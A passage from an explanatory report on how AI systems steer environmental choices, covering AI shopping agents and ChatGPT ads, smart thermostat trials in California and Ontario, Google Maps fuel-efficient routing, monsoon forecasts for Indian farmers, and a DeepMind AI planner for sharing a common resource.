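Sellers can also adapt to the buying agents. In the same study, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but the best one added 23.6 points. A manufacturer could use the same method to make a fridge sound more energy-efficient than it is.

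All of these models date from 2025, and their biases can change with an update. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top between its preview and final versions. Agents will probably continue to have such biases, but the details may differ in each new model.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October) reports that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns and that ads are now available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, although the 63 countries it counts in September plus the 26 new ones make 89.

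When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, its rules kept them separate from answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that ads appeared below the answer with a "sponsored" label, and only for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI chose ads based on the conversation, past chats and how the user had responded to earlier ads. It excluded conversations about health, mental health and politics, but the report mentions no such exclusion for cars or heating. Free users could turn ads off, but they then got fewer daily messages.

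If ChatGPT's answers stay separate from its ads, the neutral chat in the bookshop experiment is a better indication of the ads' effect on choices than the persuasive chat, and that effect may be small. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has said that letting advertisers pay for a higher rank would be "catastrophic". But outsiders can't see the instructions behind an answer, so they would need tests to check that advertisers don't influence it.

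The format of ChatGPT's ads is already changing. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply. In January, The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* described plans for a bigger change, which would let users ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. A boiler company's ad that could answer "will it heat my house?" would be much closer to the persuasive chat, even with a clear label.

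AI products other than ChatGPT also have ads. Salvi and colleagues cite a report that Google had put them in its AI search summaries by October 2024. Users may not welcome ads in chatbot answers. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% found them unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable. The sample is tiny, and opinions may have shifted now that so many people have seen such ads.

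### The same standards for green steering

Steering shoppers towards low-carbon products is better justified than steering them towards a sponsor's products, because emissions harm people who have no say in the purchase. That harm can justify the aim, but it doesn't entitle a shop to hide what it is doing. Shoppers still have good reason to ask who set the aim, whether they can refuse it and whether the claims are true.

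Shops can easily use carbon ranking without telling shoppers. Vestrum and colleagues argue that an explicit λ makes the trade-off easy to inspect and audit. The shop's engineers can do this, but shoppers see only a list. Quietly raising λ is much the same as quietly moving sponsored books to the top. A shop could instead say that it favours low-carbon products and let people switch the preference off. Better still, it could let shoppers set λ themselves. The ranking would then no longer be steering them, because they would have chosen its aim.

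The green explanations are more transparent because they state the environmental reason openly, but their claims about invented customers are false. Salvi and colleagues count plausible but unverifiable claims as a persuasion tactic when a model uses them to sell a sponsored book, and such claims are no more honest when a model uses them to promote recyclable coffee packaging.

An accurate energy label meets these standards best because it grades every option on the same published scale and leaves the decision to the buyer. Under the launch rules, ChatGPT's ads disclose the sponsor, but the user's consent is weaker when refusing ads means paying or getting fewer messages.

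More than half of readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels, so a notice that "we favour greener products" may not help people resist a persuasive green assistant either. Describing the alternatives fairly probably matters more than disclosure. An assistant that recommends a heat pump should describe the gas boiler's lower purchase price as fully as the heat pump's lower emissions.

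Some commercial steering will also favour greener products. If a heat pump manufacturer pays for a recommendation, that recommendation is still an ad and needs the same label as a gas boiler company's ad.

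## Automated control in homes, on roads and on farms

A smart thermostat can change a home's temperature automatically, and a navigation app can rank one route above another. Farm software often only gives advice, and the farmer decides what to sow. In all these cases people can ignore or override the software, and the environmental effect depends heavily on how often they do.

### What a thermostat minimises

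Like the heat pump program described earlier, a thermostat can trade cost against comfort. It could look for the temperature that minimises

total = energy cost + λ × (actual − preferred temperature)²

where λ is now the price of discomfort, and squaring the gap makes each further degree count for more. If λ is 10p, a room 1°C too cold adds 10p to the total and a room 2°C too cold adds 40p.

Suppose a householder likes 21°C in the evening and each degree of heating costs 20p an evening. These figures are invented.

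| Evening temperature | Heating cost saved | Discomfort at λ = 10p | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21°C | 0p | 0p | 0p |
| 20°C | 20p | 10p | 10p |
| 19°C | 40p | 40p | 0p |

The optimiser sets the room to 20°C. In general, it sets the temperature below the preferred one by the cost of a degree divided by 2λ, so halving λ to 5p would lower the room to 19°C. The manufacturer typically chooses the starting value of λ. Householders may be able to change it with a slider that runs from comfort to savings, but few will ever see it as a number.

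The manufacturer would predict that a setting of 20°C instead of 21°C saves 20p an evening, or £6 over 30 evenings. But suppose the householder feels cold on ten of those evenings and overrides the thermostat, turning it up to 23°C. Each of those evenings costs 40p more than it would have at 21°C, or £4 in total, which cancels the £4 saved on the other 20 evenings. If the householder had turned it up only to 21°C each time, the total saving would have been £4. The saving therefore depends on the size of the overrides as well as their number.

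An override is also evidence that the optimiser had the wrong λ or preferred temperature. Software could learn from the override and keep the house warmer, which would please the householder but reduce the predicted saving.

### Eighteen months in California

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested whether smart thermostats deliver their predicted savings in real homes. They analysed two field experiments with a total of 1,385 Californian households, recruited in places such as malls and festivals. Half the households, chosen at random, were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, while the other half kept their existing thermostats. The data included more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings, covering the 18 months from July 2012.

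The thermostat learned how heating and cooling affected indoor temperature and used this to time its changes. Users set the temperature schedule themselves and could change it from a phone. The thermostat also nudged them to save energy. It compared their settings with those of similar households and, when someone made a temporary change that used less energy, prompted them to make it permanent.

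Only 73% of the households offered a thermostat had one installed, because some declined and some had incompatible systems. The households that accepted may have differed from those that refused, so comparing them with the control group could be misleading. Brandon and colleagues therefore used the random assignment of offers to estimate the thermostat's effect on the households that had one installed.

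| | Predicted by engineers | Estimated in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3% less | 0.09% less |
| Natural gas | 4.0% less | 1.7% more |

Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. A standard calculation puts the true effect on gas use between a saving of about 2% and an increase of about 6%, which excludes the predicted 4% saving. For electricity, the range is from a 4% saving to a 4% increase, so a 1.3% saving is still possible. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed model rules it out, but their published standard error doesn't seem to support that.

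Manufacturers advertised much larger savings. Ecobee, a Canadian thermostat company, claimed savings of up to 23%, but only on heating and cooling. Those account for almost 40% of the energy an American home uses, so the claim amounts to about 9% of the total at most. Ecobee also used a home kept at one temperature all day as its baseline, so a household that already turned the heating down at bedtime would save less.

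### What the overrides explain

The typical user set a schedule on the day of installation, with temperatures broadly in line with US government advice (20°C for heating and about 26°C for cooling), so poor programming was not the problem. But in a log of almost four million events from 372 of the thermostats, people also overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually to use more energy by making the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

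The phone app probably made this easier. Someone in bed could use it to switch off the heating in an empty living room, but could just as easily warm the bedroom. Overriding the schedule can also be sensible for people who never know when they'll be home. A few households scheduled about 13°C, which practically turned the heating off, and then overrode it whenever they came home.

Brandon and colleagues sorted the Northern California households by how they used the device, to see whether behaviour explained the missing savings. Those that programmed more settings than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. These savings resemble the manufacturers' claims. The tenth that overrode the device most often used about 32% more gas than the control group.

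The researchers warn against reading these comparisons as cause and effect. In their data, households that were offered a thermostat but don't appear in the log used about 12% more gas than the control group. These households include everyone who never had the thermostat installed, so the device can't have caused all of the difference. People who program six temperatures a day probably pay attention to their gas use in other ways too. The overrides are a convincing explanation for much of the gap between prediction and result, but the trial did not vary them at random, so their share of the gap is unknown.

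Rebound may also have contributed, since a household that expects lower bills might choose a warmer schedule for the whole winter. The small rise in gas use fits this explanation but could also be chance, and the researchers couldn't see what temperatures the control group chose.

These findings weaken the case for subsidising smart thermostats to cut emissions, as many American energy companies were doing. Owners may still value having a house that is warm when they want it to be, and Brandon and colleagues suggest that they may also value the devices for coping with extreme weather.

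### A thermostat that follows the price

More than 90% of households in Ontario, Canada, pay time-of-use prices, which make electricity more expensive at busy times of day. In summer, the most expensive period is from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied whether a thermostat could respond to these prices for its owner.

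They worked with Ecobee on the launch of Eco+, a set of new features for existing thermostats. One feature raised the target temperature when electricity was expensive, so the air conditioning ran less, and could cool the house slightly beforehand. A slider from 1 to 5 controlled how far the temperature could move, from about 0.6°C to 2.2°C. The default was 4, and 1 turned the feature off.

On 6 August 2019, Ecobee invited a random group of thermostat owners to enrol. The main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group. Their owners had agreed earlier to share data for research but didn't know they were in an experiment.

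In homes where the invitation led to the feature switching on, the target temperature rose by an average of 0.9°C during the six hours when electricity was expensive. The air conditioning ran about 44 minutes less over those hours, a reduction of 88%. The estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of the range, about 60% by a standard calculation, is a large reduction.

The average loss of comfort was small, with homes a little over 0.1°C away from the temperature people preferred. Motion sensor data showed that the third of households most often at home in the daytime were about 0.3°C from their preferred temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., while the rest had no significant loss of comfort. Much of the saving came from not cooling empty houses.

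Across all the households, people overrode the thermostat during the expensive hours on only about 5% of summer days, and slightly more often when it was hot. An override appeared to cancel nearly all of the saving while it lasted, though too few people did it for a precise estimate. Among enrolled households, 72% had the same slider setting in January as when they signed up. Of those who changed it, nearly as many chose more savings as chose more comfort.

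The financial savings were modest. Blonz and colleagues had no billing data, so they converted running time into electricity use with typical figures for Ontario's air conditioners. They estimated a reduction of 1.6 to 2.2 kWh a day, worth 22 to 29 Canadian cents, or C$20 to C$27 over a summer. They also estimated the effect of giving away 100,000 smart thermostats, as Ontario had planned in 2017. If 24% of them ran the feature, demand between 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a small power station built for peak demand.

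### Why both results can hold

The California trial measured the effect of replacing an ordinary thermostat with a smart one. Everyone in the Ontario trial already had a smart thermostat, so that trial measured only the effect of adding one more feature.

| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Same at every hour for most homes | Higher on weekday afternoons |
| Who planned the saving | The household, through its schedule | The software |
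| Measurement | Metered electricity and gas | Running time of the air conditioning |
| Period | 18 months, all seasons | August and September |
| Overrides | About 1.7 a day, at any hour | On about 5% of summer days, counting expensive hours only |

Time-of-use prices let the Ontario software save money by moving cooling away from expensive hours, such as those after a price rise at 11 a.m. If electricity costs the same all day, a thermostat can cut the bill mainly by using less of it, which means either less waste or less comfort. Blonz and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the California one to the combination of automation and varying prices, along with newer thermostats.

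Who plans the saving also matters. Californians had to choose an energy-saving schedule and remember to follow it every evening, whereas Ontarians who had accepted Eco+ saved energy without doing anything, even if they forgot about it.

The override rates are less comparable than they look. The Ontario count covers only six hours of the day, when many people were out at work, and excludes days when the owner had already fixed the temperature by 10 a.m. The same households might have overridden the automatic settings far more often on a January evening.

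The Californian data also provide weak evidence that timing matters. On 18 days when the local electricity company asked customers to cut back, homes with smart thermostats used 4% less electricity than they otherwise would have. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no significant effect, and the analysis included so many subgroups that a few positive results could arise by chance. But the saving appeared when there was a particular reason to use less, as in Ontario.

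Neither trial measured emissions. Blonz and colleagues found that households used less cooling over the whole day, so they weren't just shifting consumption to other times. But the software followed only the price, and the cheapest hours are not always the cleanest, as with the water tank heated at night.

### A route that burns less fuel

Navigation apps involve a similar trade-off between travel time and fuel use. In October 2021, Google Maps began offering American drivers routes that use less fuel, and Google has since extended the feature to many other countries. The app has to predict how much fuel each route would burn before recommending one.

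According to Google, the prediction accounts for hills, stop-and-go traffic, the type of road and the average consumption of vehicles in the region. In *More ways to drive sustainably and save money with Google Maps*, Lozano-Aguilera (2022) explains that the company trained machine-learning models on the most popular engine types in each region, using driving patterns from Maps, work by an American government laboratory and data from the European Environment Agency.

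The best route can depend on the car's engine. Diesel cars do relatively well on motorways, while hybrid and electric cars recover energy when they brake, which helps them in towns. Drivers can enter their engine type in the app. If they don't, the app defaults to petrol in most countries, so it may recommend the wrong route for an electric car.

The app then applies a rule that combines fuel and time. If the preference for efficient routes is on, Maps recommends the most efficient route when it takes roughly as long as the fastest. When the extra time is significant or the fuel saving is small, Maps shows the difference so the driver can compare the routes. If the preference is off, Maps gives the driver the fastest route and marks the most efficient alternative with a green leaf.

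Lozano-Aguilera, a product manager at Google, gives the example of a drive from Athlone to Limerick in Ireland, which takes over an hour and a half. An alternative route would take nine minutes longer and use nearly 30% less fuel. Some drivers would gladly take it and others wouldn't, which is a good reason to ask them. If the delay were only one minute, few people would compare the options, and most would probably follow whichever route the app had already selected.

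### Three million tonnes, by Google's own count

Google's *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* estimates that fuel-efficient routing prevented over 3 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Google states that nobody has independently verified this estimate. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* gives a figure of over 2.7 million tonnes for 2024.

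Google estimates fuel savings by subtracting the total fuel used on the efficient routes that drivers chose from the fuel it predicts they would have used on the fastest routes. If the fastest route needs 3.0 litres and the chosen one 2.7, Google counts 0.3 litres as saved. It then adjusts the total for factors such as the mix of vehicles and the emissions from producing fuel.

The fastest route is a reasonable guess at what drivers would have done, since Maps would have recommended it. But a commuter who has taken the more fuel-efficient road for years saves no extra fuel by taking it with Maps running. If half the drivers in the example would have taken the 2.7-litre route anyway, the true saving would average 0.15 litres. The comparison can also understate the saving, because a driver without the feature might have chosen a scenic road that burned more fuel than the fastest one.

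The predictions could also exaggerate the saving. Suppose two routes use the same amount of fuel, but the model's errors make one look slightly better. The app picks that route, and Google records a saving that doesn't exist. When a program picks the lowest of several uncertain estimates, the one it picks tends to be too low. Measuring fuel use would remove this problem, but Google acknowledges that it lacks primary data and precise information about what people did.

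Google's published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Google estimates that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025, together saving 2.1 million litres of fuel and 4,000 tonnes of emissions. That is 47 millilitres of fuel and 89 grams of emissions per person for the month. ESG News reports that the feature is used for 500 million trips a month worldwide. At that rate, the 2024 total works out to about 450 grams of emissions saved per trip, five times what the average Brazilian user saved in a month. Google may have counted different things as a fuel-efficient route in the two cases. For example, many efficient routes are also the fastest, and those save nothing by Google's method.

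The total saving could be smaller still because cheaper trips encourage a little more driving, and the adjustments Google lists don't include this rebound effect. Sending thousands of cars down one quiet street can also slow everyone on it, and AI planners for shared resources such as roads have to solve this kind of problem.

Google could answer much of this with an experiment. It could switch the feature off for a random group of drivers, much as Ecobee invited only some of its customers, and compare how much fuel the cars in each group used. Google could then measure the feature's effect without guessing which road each driver would otherwise have taken.

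Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* credits nine of the company's products with helping others to avoid about 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and compares this with Google's own emissions, which are about a third as large. The routing estimate contributes around 7% of the total. Nest thermostats are also included, and the Californian trial is a reason to ask how Google estimated their share. Google (2025) has published principles for such calculations, but following them consistently doesn't make up for the lack of a control group.

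### Forecasts that reach farmers

On a farm that depends on rain, the most important decision may be when to plant. Many Indian farmers wait for the summer monsoon before planting. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die and the farmers then have to buy more seed. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. A forecast a few weeks ahead can help them choose a date, a crop and how much land to plant.

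In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts drew on Google's NeuralGCM, which combines equations of atmospheric physics with machine learning, and on an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Some of those farmers won't have read the message, and others will have read it but planted as they always do.

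*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on what farmers do with such a forecast. It reports a randomised trial in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana, where farmers in only some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who got bad news, a forecast of later rains than they had expected, planted less land. Those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser.

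The forecasts in that trial used a method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not an AI weather model. The method relies on early signs of the monsoon in the atmosphere. The trial shows that farmers act on a forecast they find credible. They should also act on an AI forecast that is equally accurate and trusted, but one bad year could damage that trust.

The trial also shows how an average can hide an effect. If half the farmers plant more and half plant less, total planting may barely change. Similarly, a good forecast doesn't necessarily save resources, because it helps farmers avoid wasting seed in a bad year but encourages them to use more fertiliser in a good one.

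Farmers can also ask chatbots how much fertiliser or water to use, but randomised trials that measure what they then apply seem to be scarce. The nearest evidence comes from simpler phone services, such as text messages. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) pooled trials of this kind of advice in *Realizing the potential of digital development* and found that it raised yields by 4% and the odds of using recommended inputs by 22%. If 30% of farmers already used an input, that would raise the share to about 34%. These services often recommended fertiliser or lime to farmers who used little of either, so farmers who followed that advice used more.

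On farms that already use a lot of fertiliser, the right advice depends on the aim. The figures below are invented, with grain priced at $200 a tonne and nitrogen at $1 a kilogram.

| Nitrogen per hectare | Grain per hectare | Income after paying for nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 5.0 tonnes | $900 |
| 140 kg | 5.4 tonnes | $940 |
| 180 kg | 5.5 tonnes | $920 |

A chatbot maximising the harvest would recommend 180 kg, and one maximising profit would recommend 140 kg. Counting the pollution from nitrogen that washes into rivers could lower the recommendation to 100 kg, if the extra 40 kg did more than $40 of damage. A farmer who asks "how much should I use?" hasn't specified a goal, and the chatbot may answer without stating which one it assumed.

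### Objectives, defaults and overrides

An automated system's objective has to include what people want to save. Ecobee's software responded to price, and Google's rule weighs fuel against time. Ignoring comfort or delay would have increased the projected savings but annoyed more users. A sound objective doesn't guarantee a saving, however. The Californian thermostats had sensible schedules but produced no detectable saving.

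In Ontario, far more of the potential saving was lost at enrolment than through overrides. About 80% of invited households signed up for Eco+, but the price feature couldn't start until they named their electricity company and confirmed that they paid time-of-use prices. Many skipped those questions or didn't know the answers. Only 367 of the 1,319 invited households ever had the feature running, although nearly everyone in the province paid such prices. Having installers fill in those details might increase the saving more than a better algorithm would. Blonz and colleagues estimate that raising activation from 24% to 50% would roughly double the reduction in peak demand.

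Most Ontarians left the slider at its default setting, and a company could exploit that by choosing a default that suits an electricity supplier more than the household. The low override rate suggests that few people found level 4 unbearable, but people also leave settings alone because they have forgotten about them.

Making overrides harder would protect the predicted savings, at least for a while. But people may accept automatic control because they can reverse it, and someone who can't warm a cold bedroom may disconnect the thermostat. Ecobee's approach is a reasonable compromise because its overrides normally expire at the next scheduled temperature change. A person who feels too hot at 3 p.m. can cool the house at once without cancelling the next day's saving.

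## AI planners for shared resources

When people share a fishing ground or aquifer, whatever one of them takes is gone for the others, and it is hard to keep anyone out. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* defines a common-pool resource by these two features. A team led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has trained an AI planner to share out such a resource. In an online game, people earned more under the planner than under simple sharing rules, but they preferred a short formula that the researchers derived from the planner. Real communities have also managed shared resources under rules they wrote themselves.

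### Why four boats empty a lake

Suppose four boats fish a lake that can hold 200 tonnes of fish. The stock left at the end of each year grows by 40%, up to that limit. If the boats together catch 57 tonnes a year, the remaining 143 tonnes grow back to 200, so each boat can take a little over 14 tonnes a year indefinitely.

Suppose one boat takes an extra 10 tonnes. Those fish would have become 14 tonnes by the following year. To restore the lake, the boats must then catch 14 tonnes less between them, or 3.5 tonnes less each. The boat that took extra is still 6.5 tonnes ahead. The table shows how boat A fares over the two years, compared with everyone holding back.

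| | Other three hold back | Other three take 10 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Boat A holds back | 0 | −10.5 tonnes |
| Boat A takes 10 extra | +6.5 tonnes | −4 tonnes |

Boat A gains 6.5 tonnes by taking extra, whatever the others do. But if all four boats take extra, each ends up 4 tonnes worse off, a result known as the "tragedy of the commons". If they keep taking 24 tonnes each, they catch the last fish in the third year.

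### A game with 200 flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, turned the problem into a game for groups of four. A "manager" hands out flowers from a field. Each player keeps some as points, which are worth money, and returns the rest. Returned flowers grow by 40%, so returning one is like leaving a fish in the lake. The rule is

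next pool = min(200, pool − handed out + 1.4 × returned)

and a pool that reaches zero never recovers. If the manager hands out the whole pool each round, the group can keep about 29% of it (1 − 1/1.4) and sustain the field for ever.

An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), shows how quickly a group can deplete the shared pool. In a sample round, the manager gives four players 50 flowers each, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8, so the pool shrinks by 70% in one round.

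The researchers compared their planner with three fixed rules, all versions of one formula:

offer = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (own return / total returned)

Here w sets how equal the offers are. The rules would split those 58.8 flowers as follows.

| Returned last round | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
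| 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Equal sharing rewards players who return nothing, because their next offer is as large as everyone else's. Proportional sharing removes that incentive, but it permanently excludes any player who returns nothing once, because they receive no flowers and so have nothing to return in the next round.

### Training the planner on imitation players

Koster and his co-authors recorded 537 games between real people. They then trained neural networks to imitate the players by predicting what share of an offer a person would return, given the size of the pool, the current offers and everyone's previous returns.

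Next, they trained the planner by reinforcement learning in games against these imitations. Its reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. It could divide the pool in any way, including holding some back. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people.

Finally, 640 new people played in 160 groups, 40 under each fixed rule and 40 under the planner. They didn't know how many rounds there would be. In the table, inequality is the Gini coefficient of the players' earnings, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 0.75 if one player in a group of four gets everything.

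| Rule | Lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

Players under the planner kept about 150% more in total than under proportional sharing, the best of the fixed rules, and their gains were more evenly distributed. Inequality was even lower under equal and mixed sharing, but mainly because most of those groups ran out of flowers and nobody earned much.

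The planner has two figures because the paper's wording is ambiguous. It reports that 65% of games lasted and that "55% of these" had all four players. Read literally, that is 36% of all games. But 55% of the 26 surviving games isn't a whole number, while 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22, so 55% of all games may be the right figure. If 36% is right, the planner kept whole groups together only slightly more often than mixed sharing did. About a third of the planner's games failed, ending with an empty field.

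Altogether, 4,952 people took part in the project, including those in three later experiments.

### Tough when flowers are scarce

The planner shared flowers almost equally when the pool was full and favoured people who returned a lot when it was low. To confirm this, the researchers gave it false readings of the pool in simulated games. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule. When the reading was too high, its offers became more equal.

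The planner also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then offered them a fairly generous amount, which was enough for them to start contributing again. Under proportional sharing, players who were cut off could never come back.

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people who have to live with it, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that did something similar. They kept the equation for the fixed rules but let w depend on the pool:

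w = (pool / 200)²²

The large exponent makes the rule very sensitive when the pool is nearly full. With 200 flowers, sharing is fully equal. At 190, w is 0.32, at 180 it is 0.10, and at 150 it is practically zero. Someone who returned nothing gets less than one flower until the pool recovers to above about 170. Players could return only whole flowers, so until then that person has nothing to return and is effectively excluded.

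The formula also weakens the incentive to keep extra flowers. Suppose a group is sustaining a full pool and one player keeps 10 extra flowers, which reduces the next pool to 186. Under equal sharing, that player's next offer falls from 50 to 46.5, a loss of only 3.5 flowers. Under the formula, it falls to about 38, so the player loses about 12 flowers after gaining 10.

### The rule that players preferred

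In a second experiment, with 40 new groups for each rule, the formula and the planner both produced higher total returns than proportional sharing. Their totals did not differ significantly, but the formula produced less inequality. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on 990 games and tested it against the formula, with 80 groups for each. The new planner produced a higher total return than the formula, but again with more inequality.

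Players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were keener to play under it again.

Part of that preference may have come from the instructions. The researchers explained the formula in a few plain sentences about full and empty fields, but they told people under the planner only that the manager aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. It is therefore hard to tell whether players disliked the planner's decisions or just the lack of an explanation. Giving some groups the formula with only the planner's vague description would separate the two.

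The planner's decisions may well have mattered too. The supplement to the earlier version of the paper shows that the planner sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, and that the formula did this much less often. Anyone treated like that would probably call the planner unfair, however well it explained its aims.

For a real fishery, the formula looks like the better product of this research, because it gives up little or no total return and a fisher could check a quota with a calculator.

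### What total return leaves out

The planner was rewarded only for the total that players kept, so a point for the richest player counted as much as a point for someone who had nothing. It still produced fairly equal outcomes because, in this particular game, keeping everyone playing helped to raise the total. Equality and the total rose together only up to a point. In simulations that added a penalty for inequality, heavier penalties made earnings more equal but lowered the total.

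The flowers had no value either, except as a source of future points. Any left after the last round were worth nothing, so a perfect maximiser given the game's length would gain nothing by saving them. The planner doesn't seem to have run the field down like this. Simulated games under it lasted 271 rounds on average, far beyond the 40 it trained on, compared with 105 under proportional sharing and 32 under equal sharing. But a fishery has users who aren't born yet, and other animals eat the fish. A planner would account for neither unless someone included them in its objective, just as a heat pump program doesn't account for carbon if its designer left it out.

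### Shutting people out

Temporary exclusion can be defended because it gives the pool time to recover, protects people who contribute from those who don't, and is much kinder than the proportional rule. Communities that manage their own resources also punish rule-breakers.

The stakes in the game were low, though. A point was worth 0.8p, so a player who missed a round lost only pennies, whereas a fisher who loses a season's quota might lose the boat. The planner and the formula were also strictest when the resource was scarce, which in a drought would mean cutting off irrigators when they most need water.

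Neither can distinguish people who refuse to contribute from those who are unable to. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, suggests a partial remedy. Its players started with unequal amounts of money, and the planner was trained on their votes instead of their total earnings. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep mechanism design* that this planner assessed contributions relative to what each player had available. It still withheld money from people who gave relatively little, and it won more votes than the rival rules. However, they acknowledge that a majority can vote for a rule that is unfair to a minority.

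People accept exclusion more easily if it is brief, if they know the rule in advance and if they can explain why they fell short. The formula meets the first two conditions reasonably well, but neither it nor the planner let players explain themselves. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment on a gentler approach, in which some groups received guidance on restorative justice while they built their own enforcement system.

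### When people differ from the imitations

The imitations predicted surprisingly well how real groups would do under the planner and the formula, even though the researchers had trained them before anyone played under the formula. The planner also remained successful as groups gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, their total return rose from game to game under the retrained planner and fell under proportional sharing.

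But all the players came from the same recruitment website and lived in the UK or the US. Irrigators who have known each other for decades may be more forgiving than strangers online, or may bear grudges. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of this kind can predict badly outside the conditions they were trained on, and can miss the point at which a whole group changes its behaviour. If one respected fisher began ignoring quotas, others might follow within a week, and a planner trained on data from more stable periods would have seen no examples of this.

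People may also behave differently when they know a planner is learning from them. If this year's catches determine next year's rule, a fishing fleet has a reason to adjust its catch now to get a more favourable rule later. Tacchetti and colleagues note that neither the finished rule nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand such strategic behaviour.

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a planner that infers people's hidden traits and adapts to them. Such a planner might help with unfamiliar groups, but fishers could reasonably object to a quota that depends on a program's estimate of their character.

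### Farmers who wrote their own limit

The players in Koster's study could not talk, vote or punish each other. The researchers imposed these limits to find out what a planner could achieve without such help. The planner outperformed other rules imposed from above, but the study can't show that it would outperform a group that was free to organise itself.

Such groups can manage shared resources well. Ostrom challenged the assumption that communities could not find their own ways to avoid the tragedy of the commons, as Anderies and Janssen (2012) explain in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*. In an online experiment by Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues, players chose how much of a resource to extract while seeing its state and their neighbours' behaviour. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* reports that players tended to cooperate when they had shared goals and the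 game was long enough for them to benefit from restraint.

In 2013, farmers in Sheridan County, Kansas, who irrigate from the shrinking Ogallala aquifer, became the first group in the state to adopt a new kind of local conservation plan, according to Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Dramatically and Profitably Pare Water for Irrigation*. The plan limits pumping to 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20% less than past use, according to Kansas State University. A five-year total lets a farmer pump more in a dry year and make up for it in a wet one, without a planner adjusting anyone's share.

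Farm Progress' *Data shows pumping reductions successful in slowing aquifer decline* reports that pumping fell by 44% from its 2002–2012 average and that the aquifer's decline slowed in the first two years and stopped in 2015. Weather may explain some of the drop in pumping, since the figure only compares use before and after. Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Cut Ogallala Water Use and Still Make Money* reports that corn yields were only 1.2% lower inside the boundary than outside it. Income after variable costs was 4.3% higher inside because farmers spent less on inputs such as energy for pumping.

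The case may also not generalise, because farmers who agree to restrict themselves may be unusually cooperative or unusually worried about their wells. KCUR (2024) reports that the largest average declines in 2023 were in parts of Kansas with no reduction plans, so not all communities had followed the farmers' example. The farmers' plan also became law once the state's chief engineer approved it, so they had the state's support.

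Evidence from elsewhere on local management is mixed. Communities in Velondriake, Madagascar, began by temporarily closing octopus grounds, then banned destructive fishing methods and set up six permanent marine reserves, according to *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*. But *Community-Based Management*, a study of Sámi reindeer herders, says reforms that hand control to local users have a mixed record. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) argues that local management is more fragile without links to higher levels of government.

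The best arrangement may therefore combine local rules with outside enforcement, and an AI planner would have to add something to that. It could adjust quotas as the resource changes, faster than an annual meeting can. But it can't give people the sense of ownership that comes from helping to write the rules. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, lists having a say in decisions among the principles its findings support.

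### From flowers to fish and groundwater

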